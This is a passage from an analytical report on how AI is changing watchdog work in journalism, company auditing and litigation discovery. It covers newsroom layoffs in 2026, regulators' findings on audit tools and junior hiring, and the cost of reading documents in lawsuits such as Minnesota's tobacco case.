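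Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots less often mentioned publishers that had blocked AI crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting those publishers' sites. It's hard to believe this could have reduced visits by 7 percent within six weeks. OpenAI's main crawler collected text for training future models, and blocking it could not remove articles that ChatGPT had already learned from. Even now, chatbots also send very few visitors to news sites. The fall in visits was no longer statistically clear after about 20 weeks, and there was no sign of one among publishers ranked 101st to 500th. It is safer to conclude that blocking brought no readers back. Blocking may still have been worthwhile for publishers that hoped to sell licences to AI companies, a motive Zhao and Berman acknowledge.

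The publishers also changed their pages. Compared with the 100 biggest retail sites, their pages gained 68 percent more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50 percent more advertising and tracking code. The number of page sections marked as articles fell by 31 percent, though the evidence for that is weaker. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards content that AI can't easily copy. Their figures only partly support this interpretation, because pictures and video did not clearly grow faster than on the retail sites. Extra buttons and advertising code may help a publisher earn more from each visit, but they don't add reporting.

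The study found no sign in hiring data that AI was replacing journalists. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writers, editors and similar staff rose by 7.6 a month per publisher relative to those for other jobs. Advertisements for both groups were falling, however, so the relative rise doesn't mean that publishers hired more journalists. If monthly advertisements fell from 20 to 15 for writers and from 40 to 27 for other staff, that would count as a gain of eight for writers. The category also mixes reporters with technical writers and "content specialists", and job advertisements don't show layoffs. The result is decent evidence that large publishers did not rush to replace writers with 2023 chatbots, but it doesn't show how a chain of struggling local newspapers would use the much more capable agents available in 2026.

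### The layoffs of 2026

Newsrooms made heavy cuts in 2026, and only some managements mentioned AI.

| Company | Cut | Reason given | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, February | About a third of staff | Steep fall in online traffic | Falling income |
| Scripps (television), from August | 268 jobs announced at first | Streaming, central production, automation and AI | Partly AI tools |
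| McClatchy, September | More than 90 union jobs | Too little interest from subscribers | Falling income |
| USA Today Co., September | Number not disclosed | Audience habits, technology, pressure on advertising | Falling income |
| Lee Enterprises, late summer | "Severe" layoffs, according to Medill | None in Medill's account | Unclear |

The *Washington Post*'s executive editor called its layoffs necessary for the company's stability, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026). If AI-generated answers took some of the newspaper's readers, AI contributed to those layoffs without doing any of the journalists' work.

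USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, has the clearest financial explanation. A senior executive told staff that "continued pressure on advertising and revenue models" was changing the economics of journalism. Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026) reports that the company later announced a plan to save $100 million a year. Quarterly revenue was $519.2 million, about $41.5 million less than a year earlier. Four quarters like that would reduce revenue by $166 million, more than the planned savings. The company's net loss, however, shrank from $39.2 million to $4.6 million.

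McClatchy's explanations for the layoffs are harder to reconcile. Greg Farmer, its head of local news, wrote to staff that the company had kept up its investment in local reporters for five years and measured the results. "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment," he wrote, according to the Free Speech Center's *For U.S. newspapers, tough summer draws to a close with McClatchy* (2026). Someone close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the layoffs were not about AI. The company told the Idaho journalists' union that it could pay the wages. Two months later, its chief operating officer told staff that automation would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat."

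All of these statements could be true. McClatchy may have been able to pay the reporters but decided that they brought in too little money. It also had a legal reason to avoid saying it lacked the money, because a US employer that tells a union it can't afford wages may have to show the union its financial records. Before the layoffs, the company said it had 35 more reporting positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. Paid digital subscriptions still fell by 17 percent in a year. The drop is only weak evidence that reporters don't attract subscribers, because visitors to the newspapers' sites fell by 39 percent over the same period.

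The union's figures for the size of the cut differ. The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) gives the higher figure in its title, while the Associated Press story on the Free Speech Center's site cites the union for a figure of about 30 percent. Neither figure includes editors or staff at the 13 McClatchy newspapers without a union.

The losses matter for oversight because so many of them were watchdog jobs:

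- Tacoma lost its only reporter covering city hall and local schools.
- The *Charlotte Observer* lost both of its investigative reporters.
- The *Kansas City Star* lost a team covering government accountability.
- The *Miami Herald* lost its city hall reporter and everyone covering Broward County.
- The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.

Newspapers also cut political staff first when Craigslist took their classified advertising. No AI tool could have replaced the political desk then, so there is reason to doubt that AI is the main cause now. *The Scapegoat* (Smith, 2026) makes the related argument that people are driving the changes at McClatchy and AI is getting the blame.

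Union contracts did little to prevent the cuts. In July 2026, journalists at McClatchy's newspapers in Washington State and Idaho won a contract that bars the company from replacing staff with AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (2026) recounts that the layoffs came two months later. A clause like that can stop a newspaper from giving its reporters' tasks to AI, but it can't stop the newspaper from losing income. Bryan Clark, a columnist who lost his job at the *Statesman*, said the union would go to arbitration if AI started filling the gaps. The union would probably have a strong case if an AI agent began writing up Boise council meetings, but a much weaker one if nobody covered them.

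Management at Scripps, which owns local television stations, connected its job cuts to AI. Agility PR's *August 2026, Scripps cuts jobs in streaming, automation, AI push* (2026) reports that Scripps planned to move resources from production to reporting in the field. By October the company was eliminating 431 positions and creating more than 100, according to Editor and Publisher's *Scripps eliminates 431 positions as it reshapes local news operations* (2026). The new positions would replace only about one in four of the lost jobs, but a station could still end up with more people reporting in the field if the new jobs went to field reporters and most of the lost ones were in control rooms.

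### Who keeps the savings

The optimistic view is that AI lets a small newsroom do work that once required a large one. GIJN argues that the tools are especially useful for small independent and non-profit outlets. The three news reporters at the *Southern Illinoisan*, for example, can't attend every board meeting in their region, but an agent could read every agenda and set of minutes that the boards put online and tell them which meeting is worth attending. It could also spot a contract that keeps going to the same bidder.

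Pessimists expect owners to keep the savings. Because investigations are a public good, making them cheaper may not change whether a publisher funds them. Suppose an investigation costs $100,000 and brings in $30,000 from new subscribers. If AI cuts the cost to $64,000, the publisher still loses $34,000 and has a good financial reason to cancel it. But a non-profit with a $600,000 grant for investigations could use the savings to fund nine instead of six.

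Both views can therefore be right about different newsrooms. Where funders want investigations for their own sake, AI should lead to more of them, at least until reporters have more leads than they can check. Where investigations compete with cheaper ways of attracting an audience, AI makes those alternatives cheaper too. McClatchy has used it to launch sites about true crime, college sports, camping and the coastal South. Executives hardly discussed local news at the November meeting about this plan, and Kristine Sherred, a reporter in Tacoma, told Keierleber that she and her colleagues wondered "why we were even invited."

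It also matters who introduces the tools. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in Dutch media, and describes newsrooms where journalists write the guidelines, try out the tools and decide which to keep. The sample is small, and innovation managers have reason to describe the process favourably. Even so, it differs sharply from what Mills Rodrigo reports at the *Sacramento Bee*, where journalists learned about the summarising tool when an editor asked one of them to check an AI version of their own story.

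Saving money can also mean training fewer journalists. Beginners often do the summarising, transcribing and rewriting, which are among the easiest tasks to automate. In an earlier round of cuts, McClatchy closed its entire real-time news operation, according to Status, a newsletter about the media. Newsrooms that stop hiring beginners will save money for some years before they run short of experienced investigators. Nobody has yet measured how many training posts AI has removed.

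### What readers will accept

Newspapers may find that readers don't want news made with AI. *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) asked 1,223 adults in the Chicago area about AI in news and found deep scepticism towards any use beyond checking spelling and grammar. People were uncomfortable with AI writing stories, creating images, choosing which stories to prioritise, personalising coverage and even summarising the news. They were still interested in local news, which 54 percent followed every day.

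People don't always do what they tell surveys, and many who dislike AI summaries presumably still read them on Google. But in an experiment by Longoni and others, cited by Dodds and colleagues, readers rated AI-generated headlines as less accurate than human ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Labeling a story as AI-generated may therefore reduce trust in a newspaper even when the story is right. Leaving the label off would be riskier, because readers who found out later would have reason to doubt everything else in the newspaper.

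The survey counts more against McClatchy's summaries than against AI-assisted investigations, because most of the uses that people disliked affect what they read or see. A reporter who uses AI to sort 100,000 court records, checks the important ones and writes the story can honestly put their own name on it.

McClatchy's reporters have fought over whose names appear on AI versions of their stories. A byline identifies who is responsible for a story, and few reporters want to be responsible for one they didn't write. At the *Miami Herald*, where the union contract gives reporters control of their bylines, AI versions carried the words "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, credited "reporting by" the original journalists and added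 that the story was "produced with AI assistance." Reporters in many of the chain's newsrooms then refused to let the company put their names on AI versions, and editors' names appeared instead.

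## Company audit: a watchdog the law keeps in business

The law requires a listed company to have an auditor, while readers are free to replace a newspaper with an AI summary. Even if software did nearly all the checking, the company would still need a firm to sign the audit report and answer for mistakes. Auditors therefore have much less reason than reporters to fear losing income to AI. AI is more likely to change how closely they examine the accounts, what they charge and how beginners learn the job.

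### The client pays

A company that is legally required to buy an audit may still not want a thorough one. Most of the benefit goes to investors and lenders, who need to know whether the company's figures are right. The managers who prepared those figures deal with the auditor all year, and some of them would prefer one who doesn't question them too closely.

The standard example of an auditor's conflict of interest is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting and was afraid of losing a very lucrative client, according to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing outside audits of AI. The paper also cites 2014 research in which auditors tended to do worse work for clients who had shown interest in buying other services from them. A different study found no such harm in the expert reports that accountants write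 for takeover targets, so the conflict doesn't always lead to worse work.

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect audit firms. In Britain, the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) agreed to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their business, under rules introduced in 2020.

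These safeguards help, but the company still pays its auditor. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), considers all four firms materially compliant with the separation rules. Yet its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that inspectors found problems with ethics and independence in 36 percent of the audits where they examined these, apparently five out of 14.

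### How an audit works

Imagine a furniture maker that sends out 100,000 invoices a year. Its auditor would go through roughly these steps:

1. The auditor decides how large an error would have to be to matter to investors, say $1 million, and where such errors are most likely. AI can read every contract and set of board minutes and point out what has changed since last year.
2. The auditor chooses which transactions to test. Traditionally this meant a sample, often including the largest invoices. Software can give every invoice a risk score instead.
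3. Junior staff test the chosen items. They match each invoice to an order, a delivery note and a payment, ask customers to confirm what they owe, and count the stock. Software can do the matching, and drones can do some of the counting.
4. Senior staff examine the estimates. The furniture maker may value a factory at $40 million because it expects sales to recover. AI can compare that forecast with the company's earlier ones, but someone has to tell the finance director that it is too hopeful, and hold firm when the director disagrees.
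5. A partner signs an opinion on whether the statements are fair. The auditor also considers whether the company is likely to survive the coming year, which accountants call a *going concern* judgment, and, at larger American companies, whether the internal controls work.

Automation can greatly reduce the time auditors spend on routine steps. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites research by Christ and colleagues in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19.

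### Testing every transaction

Sampling is weak against rare frauds. If a fraction *p* of the invoices are fake and the auditor tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

*chance* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 100 of the furniture maker's 100,000 invoices are fake, so *p* is 0.001. A random sample of 60 has about a 6 percent chance of including at least one fake. To raise the chance to 95 percent, the auditor would have to test about 3,000 invoices. Auditors do better in practice because they look for large or odd items, but a careful fraudster keeps the fakes small and ordinary.

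Software that examines all 100,000 invoices removes this problem, but people still have to investigate the ones it flags. If it flags 2 percent as unusual, they have 2,000 to look into, which takes about 330 hours at ten minutes each. A team without that much time will raise the threshold for flagging or check only some of the flagged invoices, which is sampling again, though from a much better list.

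Testing every transaction covers only the transactions that were recorded. If a company keeps a loan out of its books, there is no entry to test. A manager who invents a customer can also invent the order and the delivery note, so that all the documents match. AI has made such forgeries easy to produce. The best protection is evidence from outside the company, such as a bank's own confirmation of a balance, and auditors relied on that long before they had AI.

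### What British inspectors found

In April 2024 the FRC asked the six largest British audit firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) how they approve and monitor automated tools. According to its *Thematic Review*, published in June 2025, all six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it. After release, they mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. There was "no formal monitoring" of the tools' effect on audit quality.

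A tool can work as designed and still make audits worse, for instance if staff stop looking at anything it hasn't flagged. A firm that only counts the tool's users would consider it a success.

The regulator understood that the firms were looking to develop this kind of monitoring. Their inquiries into the causes of bad audits sometimes covered the use of tools. The firms also accepted that their approval procedures might not deal with the particular risks of AI, and were planning changes. Only two of the six recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form, while the others said they put such warnings in training and guidance. Some firms had older tools that had never been through formal approval.

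This evidence covers 2024, when the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar help rather than for gathering audit evidence. The regulator published its first guidance on AI alongside the review, but the guidance added no new requirements (FRC, 2025).

According to the FRC's annual review, some firms were using generative AI by July 2026 to carry out audit procedures and write up the results. Inspectors had seen little of it in the audits they examined that year, though older kinds of AI, such as tools that score transactions for risk or match evidence automatically, were increasingly common. The FRC issued guidance on generative AI and agents in March 2026, and it plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI in their audits. That review should show whether those firms have begun to measure how generative AI affects audit quality.

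The annual review also shows where audits go wrong. For each area, the table gives the share of inspections that found a problem, counting only inspections that covered that area.

| Area of the audit | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in the value of long-term assets (impairment) | 47% | 49% |
| Revenue | 19% | 24% |
| Value of investments, property and financial assets | 33% | 29% |
| Provisions, including expected credit losses | 50% | 30% |
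| Stock | 48% | 26% |

The FRC chooses audits partly by risk and inspects different ones each year, so the changes may mean little. The ranking is more useful. Impairment comes first, and the problems there were usually in how well auditors had challenged managers' assumptions. That is the fourth step in the furniture example, and it depends more than the others on a person willing to argue. Faster transaction testing could give senior staff more time for these challenges, provided the firm doesn't cut the hours instead.

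### Does AI improve audits?

Fedyk and colleagues (2022) made the first large attempt to measure this. They used more than 310,000 employee profiles to work out how many AI specialists the 36 largest American audit firms employed between 2010 and 2019. They then looked at *restatements*, corrections to accounts a company has already published, which are a sign that the auditor missed something. When a firm's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation over three years (a large increase relative to the usual differences between firms), restatements became 5.0 percent less likely. The improvement came entirely from the auditors' own AI, not from AI at the companies they audited.

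Law and Shen identified AI specialists the same way but compared 648 individual offices at 163 firms. They used difference-in-differences, as the newspaper studies did, to follow each office before and after it hired its first AI employee. Both teams found that audits improved, but they disagree about fees and jobs.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | Fewer restatements | More accurate opinions, fewer serious restatements |
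| Audit fees | 2.1% lower after three years | No fall |
| Auditor jobs | 3.6% lower after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% higher |
| Junior jobs | 5.7% lower after three years, 11.8% after four | Higher |

Restatements have the same flaw as corruption charges, because both occur only when someone discovers the problem. The result on going-concern opinions is more convincing, since a company goes bankrupt whether or not its auditor predicted it. This result is decent evidence that the AI of the 2010s made audits somewhat more accurate.

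Law and Shen object that Fedyk and colleagues measured growth in staff, and slower growth does not necessarily mean lost jobs. A firm of 1,000 that would have grown to 1,100 but reaches only 1,064 is still larger than before. They also found that the result held only when they adjusted for both a firm's size and its membership of the Big Four, which overlap heavily.

Their own result has a weakness too, because an office that hires AI specialists may take work from offices that don't, and so grow while the firm as a whole shrinks. Busy offices may also be more likely to hire specialists. Law and Shen tried to address this by using the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices would hire, but cities with plenty of AI talent tend to be thriving in other ways. Neither figure is a safe guide to 2026, because both datasets end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

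*Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, a newer paper by Park, Wu and colleagues, examines how auditors' fees and results change when American listed companies adopt AI, treating AI in internal processes separately from AI in products. In Britain, the FRC says clients' use of advanced technology has had minimal impact on audits so far.

Audit firms' accounts of their improvement are hard to interpret. EY credits better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But it had also dropped some audit clients and given difficult subjects to central teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*. Dropping troublesome clients could improve a firm's results without any AI. EY expects the effects of its newest AI tools to appear only in future inspections.

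### Fewer beginners

Audit firms have long employed many juniors to do routine tests under a few partners. If software does the tests, firms need fewer juniors and so offer fewer training posts.

PwC's figures show how unclear the cause of a hiring cut can be. In September 2025 its British firm said it would cut 200 entry-level jobs, a decision that *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (Mousicos, 2025) linked to AI. A year later the firm had taken on about 1,300 young recruits, roughly the same as the year before. If the cut had brought the number down from 1,500, hiring fell by about 13 percent and then held roughly steady in a year when AI improved greatly.

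PwC's British chief executive, Marco Amitrano, rejects the AI explanation altogether. He blames economic instability and low investment, and expects recruitment to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). His American counterpart, however, said in August 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Both men have reasons to choose their words carefully, since telling applicants that the job is disappearing would put good ones off, and looking advanced helps PwC sell its advice on AI.

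KPMG plans to cut about a tenth of its American audit partners. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026) says graduate hiring is also "being switched off at the bottom". PwC's 1,300 recruits suggest this is an exaggeration, at least in Britain.

Hiring could also fall for reasons other than AI. Ward-Brennan (2026) explains in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* that the Big Four expect many graduates to leave once they qualify, and that fewer leave in a weak economy. If the share of juniors leaving each year fell from a third to a quarter, a firm with 3,000 juniors would need 750 recruits a year instead of 1,000.

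Offshoring is another rival explanation. The FRC reports that some firms are moving away from the pyramid, adding teams abroad, and increasingly asking those teams to make professional judgments as well as do routine work. When a post moves abroad, it disappears from the British figures, but the person who fills it still gets trained.

Falling enrolment in accounting courses is a third possible explanation, and in the United States the decline began before ChatGPT. But a shortage of students should leave firms with unfilled posts and push up starting pay. The Big Four in Britain still receive thousands of applications for a limited number of places, so a lack of applicants is unlikely to explain the cuts there. The economy, lower staff turnover, offshoring and AI probably all contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

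### Learning to doubt

Auditors call the habit of questioning what they are told *professional scepticism*. A junior who has matched 2,000 invoices by hand knows what ordinary invoices and ordinary mistakes look like, and may feel uneasy about a batch that is too tidy. Nobody designed invoice matching to teach scepticism, so firms could easily abolish it without noticing that juniors had lost that training.

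A study of accountants by Choi and Xie gives some reason for concern. Senior accountants stepped in when an AI system's confidence dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept its output even when the system flagged it as uncertain, according to Stanford's business school. The juniors also gained less from using it. But most of the seniors presumably learned the work by hand and had more experience, and the comparison can't show which made them careful. The field data came from small and medium-sized firms using accounting software, not from audits of large companies.

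Today's juniors will become careful in time if care comes from experience, but they may not if it comes from testing by hand. MIT's Sloan business school lists among the open questions how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI. Law firms face the same problem with their junior posts.

The FRC reports that some British audit firms now look for curiosity when they hire and reward it in performance reviews. That may help, but curious auditors still need something to compare the software's answers with. A firm could have juniors test some items by hand before seeing the AI's result, or plant known errors in practice files and record who catches them. Planting errors would also provide the measurements of quality that the six British firms lacked in 2024.

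Beginners also need experienced people to learn from. The FRC's figures show heavy workloads and high turnover among experienced staff at audit firms, so a firm may lose the seniors it relies on to catch the software's mistakes.

### Pressure on fees

Clients who see their auditor using AI are likely to ask for a discount. The FRC expects traditional fee structures to be challenged as firms weigh the savings from technology against the cost of building it. American audit partners interviewed by Law and Shen said fees had not fallen, because the tools were expensive, the auditing standards still applied and staff pay had risen.

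A discount does no harm if it is smaller than the saving. Suppose a firm charges $1 million for an audit that costs it $800,000, and AI cuts that cost by 20 percent, to $640,000. The firm can lower its fee by up to 16 percent and still make its old profit of $200,000. If a client insists on 25 percent off, the profit falls to $110,000, and the easiest way to restore it is to do less work.

When a company pushes its audit fee too low, investors suffer from the result, whereas in most markets the buyer would. Investors have little chance to notice, because a careless audit usually ends with the same one-page opinion as a careful one. Managers who ask for a lower fee may want to save money, or they may want an easy audit. The independent directors who hire the auditor are the main safeguard, and they would do well to ask how many hours of senior auditors' time the fee will buy.

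### A shared blind spot

When different people check different companies, they miss different things. If one tool checks all the companies, it may miss the same thing everywhere.

Suppose 40 companies use a new accounting trick, and four audit firms check ten of them each. Every tool has a 10 percent chance of missing the trick in all the companies it checks. On average, four companies escape detection, whether or not the firms share a tool. But if the firms use separate tools, the chance that all four tools miss the trick is one in 10,000, so at least one firm will almost certainly catch it, and regulators can warn the rest. If the firms share one tool, there is a 10 percent chance that all 40 companies escape detection.

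Sharing software would also weaken the safeguard of changing audit partners. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which restatements increased in the first two years after a new partner took over an audit, perhaps because the new partner found old mistakes. A new partner who runs the same software as the last one brings less of a fresh perspective.

In 2025 the FRC found that the largest British firms mostly use tools from their global networks or build their own. A blind spot in one of these tools is therefore more likely to affect one firm's clients in many countries than to spread from one big firm to another. Smaller firms are more likely to buy tools from outside suppliers, and may end up using the same suppliers. Big firms could also come to share blind spots through generative AI, if their separate tools rely on the same few language models.

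### Auditors who work for governments

Governments also have auditors. Inspectors general look for waste and fraud inside American federal agencies, while the Government Accountability Office reports to Congress and Britain's National Audit Office to Parliament. They don't have to please a client to keep a contract, but their budgets are set by politicians who may be responsible for the programmes under inspection. Presidents can also remove many inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once. A government that dislikes its auditor can leave the post empty or cut its funding, whereas a company has to hire a replacement.

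AI should help public auditors more than it helps newspapers, because a fixed budget buys more audits when each one costs less. Brazil's audits of its municipalities reduced later corruption, so more audits could be worthwhile. But a legislature that doesn't want more audits can use the savings to justify cutting the budget.

### The American regulator in late 2026

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, has a similar weakness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board and must approve its standards and budget, as Thomson Reuters explains. The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), but has shrunk since.

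The PCAOB's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before. The SEC also cut the salary of the board's chair by 52 percent and the other members' salaries by 42 percent. CFO Brew (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the move a check on the board's authority over audit firms and on potentially excessive burdens. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That budget would be about 12 percent below the 2025 level. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, so the cuts save money for them, not for taxpayers.

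The board is also changing what it inspects. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* promises more attention to firms' quality control systems, and the SEC's chief accountant had earlier suggested looking less at individual audit teams and partners. One board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that such a shift should allow further cuts to inspection staff.

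There is a good case for inspecting systems when one piece of software affects thousands of audits, since a flaw in it is easier to find at the centre. The FRC is also moving towards inspecting systems, but it still inspects individual audits, and these inspections show that better systems don't always lead to consistently good audits. If the PCAOB opens many fewer audit files, it will be less likely to discover that an AI tool misses things, and the British evidence suggests that the firms may not be checking either.

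The PCAOB is also changing its enforcement, and has created five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to Prickett (2026) in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Umesh reports that under the new strategy, investigators will concentrate on misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial damage. That makes sense for a regulator with less money, but it gives lower priority to careless audits that haven't yet cost investors anything, when a penalty could still prevent the loss. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In its strategy, the board promises to engage more deeply with investors, and with the companies and audit committees that choose and pay the auditors.

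## Paralegals, legal research and lawsuits against the powerful

A lawsuit can expose what auditors and regulators have missed. In discovery, a company must hand over relevant documents or risk penalties from the judge, and its managers have to answer questions under oath. Reporters can't compel anyone to do either. Junior lawyers and paralegals (trained assistants who are not lawyers) do much of the reading and sorting of this material.

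### Thirty-five million pages about cigarettes

In August 1994 the State of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the largest American cigarette companies. Smokers had been suing the industry for 40 years, and it had never paid any of them. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) attributes much of that record to hidden documents. In 1960 a jury rejected a claim over one smoker's lung cancer, apparently because it wasn't convinced that smoking had caused the disease. In 1953 a scientist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link.

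Ciresi and his co-authors represented Minnesota, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the documents they quote. Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages, compared with about 1.7 million produced in lawsuits in the 1980s. Its lawyers read them "one page at a time", according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). The team consisted of senior lawyers, not paralegals. Thousands of the pages were about tobacco beetles, and the lawyers copied only 1 to 2 percent of the total, or 350,000 to 700,000 pages.

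Walburn doesn't say how many hours the reading took. At ten seconds a page, it would have taken one person about 97,000 hours, or nearly 49 years of full-time work. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would have cost $19 million. A state suing for billions could justify spending that much, but a single smoker couldn't.

Much of the work was getting the documents. The companies' lawyers said they didn't understand phrases such as "smoking and health". Minnesota needed sixteen months and eight orders from the trial court to get the companies' indexes of their own files. The companies also withheld some 40,000 documents as confidential legal advice, and Minnesota's lawyers expected these to be the best documents of all. Courts ordered their release, partly because many contained science rather than legal advice, and partly because confidentiality does not protect communications that further a crime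 or fraud.

The case settled in May 1998, just before it went to the jury. The state was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million over five. The documents had a longer effect than the money. The judge had already ruled that more than 33 million pages should be made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998). Lawyers in many later cases then used the pages Minnesota had selected, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Minnesota Documents*. Many lawsuits end with the files still secret, so the plaintiff may be paid without the public learning what was in them.

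### Who pays to sue

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers. The company pays to collect and hand over its documents, and the plaintiff pays to read them. For a lawyer working for a contingency fee, a case makes financial sense only if

*chance of winning* × *damages* × *lawyer's share* > *cost of the case*

Suppose a case has an even chance of winning $600,000, and the lawyer would take a third. The expected fee is $100,000. If the case costs $150,000, including $90,000 for reading documents, the lawyer will turn it down. If AI cuts the reading cost by 80 percent, the total falls to $78,000 and the case is worth taking.

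Other arrangements respond differently to a fall in costs:

| Who pays | What happens when reading gets cheaper |
|---|---|
| The lawyer, for a contingency fee | The lawyer keeps the saving, so smaller cases become worthwhile |
| The losing defendant, under a fee-shifting law | Courts usually pay for hours reasonably spent, so the award shrinks along with the cost |
| Governments and donors, through legal aid and public-interest groups | The same budget covers more cases |
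| The client, by the hour | The client's bill falls, and the law firm loses income unless it charges more per hour |

Fee-shifting laws matter most where a serious abuse leads to small damages, as in many civil rights cases. Legal aid groups could also take on more of these cases, although since 1996 Congress has barred those that receive federal legal aid money from bringing class actions.

None of these arrangements depends on attracting readers, so AI threatens the income of plaintiffs' lawyers much less than that of newspapers. Cheaper investigation should help these lawyers more than it helps a typical publisher, because a lawyer who finds an incriminating memo can be paid for it.

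### What earlier software changed

Lawyers have automated document review twice before, first with keyword search. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword search on about 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth. The searches missed so many because people describe the same event in too many ways. Those who caused an accident, for example, may call it an "unfortunate situation".

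In the second method, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns to sort the rest. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this with human reading in 2011. On average, two teams using software found 77 percent of the relevant documents while reading about 2 percent of the files. People who read every file found 59 percent. One of the software teams was Cormack's own, and both were unusually skilled, so an ordinary law firm would probably have done worse. A federal judge in New York approved the method in a sex discrimination case in 2012.

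The cost of reviewing each document fell, but companies were keeping far more documents as email replaced telephone calls and paper memos. The RAND Corporation found in 2012 that review still made up about 73 percent of what large companies spent on producing electronic documents. Software seems to have helped lawyers keep up with the growing volume more than it reduced the total bill.

The volume of documents is still enormous. Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) describes millions of pages of internal documents in lawsuits that accuse Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube of designing their platforms to addict young people. At a trial in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors a message in which a Meta employee said Instagram was "like a drug", according to Fortune (2026).

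### When the defendant has the same tools

Making the other side spend money is an old defence tactic. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that aggressive discovery made smokers' cases "extremely burdensome and expensive" for their lawyers, especially those who worked alone. He said Reynolds had won by making its opponent run out of money. AI weakens one version of this tactic, which is to hide the important pages among a large number of useless ones. If reading a page costs a tenth as much, the defendant has to send ten times as many pages to impose the same cost.

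But defendants can raise costs in other ways, such as filing more motions. Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer can afford to spend $500,000 on a case, and expects to spend $300,000 on reading documents and $200,000 on arguing over motions. AI cuts the cost of reading to $30,000. If the defendant uses AI to file twice as many motions, and each one costs as much to answer as before, the total is $430,000, which the lawyer can still afford. Three times as many motions would bring the total to $630,000, which exceeds the budget. AI should also make motions cheaper to answer, but it can't shorten the hearings or the wait for a ruling.

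AI can also help defendants search plaintiffs' lives more thoroughly. Tobacco lawyers used to collect every document they could find about a smoker "from cradle to grave". In the 2026 social media trial, YouTube's lawyer displayed boxes holding about 10,000 pages of the plaintiff's medical records and said none mentioned an addiction to YouTube. AI can search such records in minutes, and some people may decide not to sue once they realise how much a company will learn about them.

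The most serious problem is that the defendant usually searches its own files and decides what is relevant. If a company has 100,000 relevant documents and its search finds a fifth of them, the plaintiff gets 20,000. However good the plaintiff's AI is, it can't read the other 80,000. The plaintiff can ask the court for a random sample of the files that the company's software rejected. The sample would reveal a search that bad, but it is much less likely to reveal that one memo is missing.

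Insiders can help plaintiffs work out what to ask for. *Investigators mine a Meta whistleblower's 2021 disclosures to build discovery roadmaps* (Kazakian and Martinian, 2026) reports that lawyers now use research that a former Meta product manager leaked to choose search terms and decide which employees' files they want searched. As AI speeds up reading, insiders become more valuable, because knowing where to look becomes a larger part of the work.

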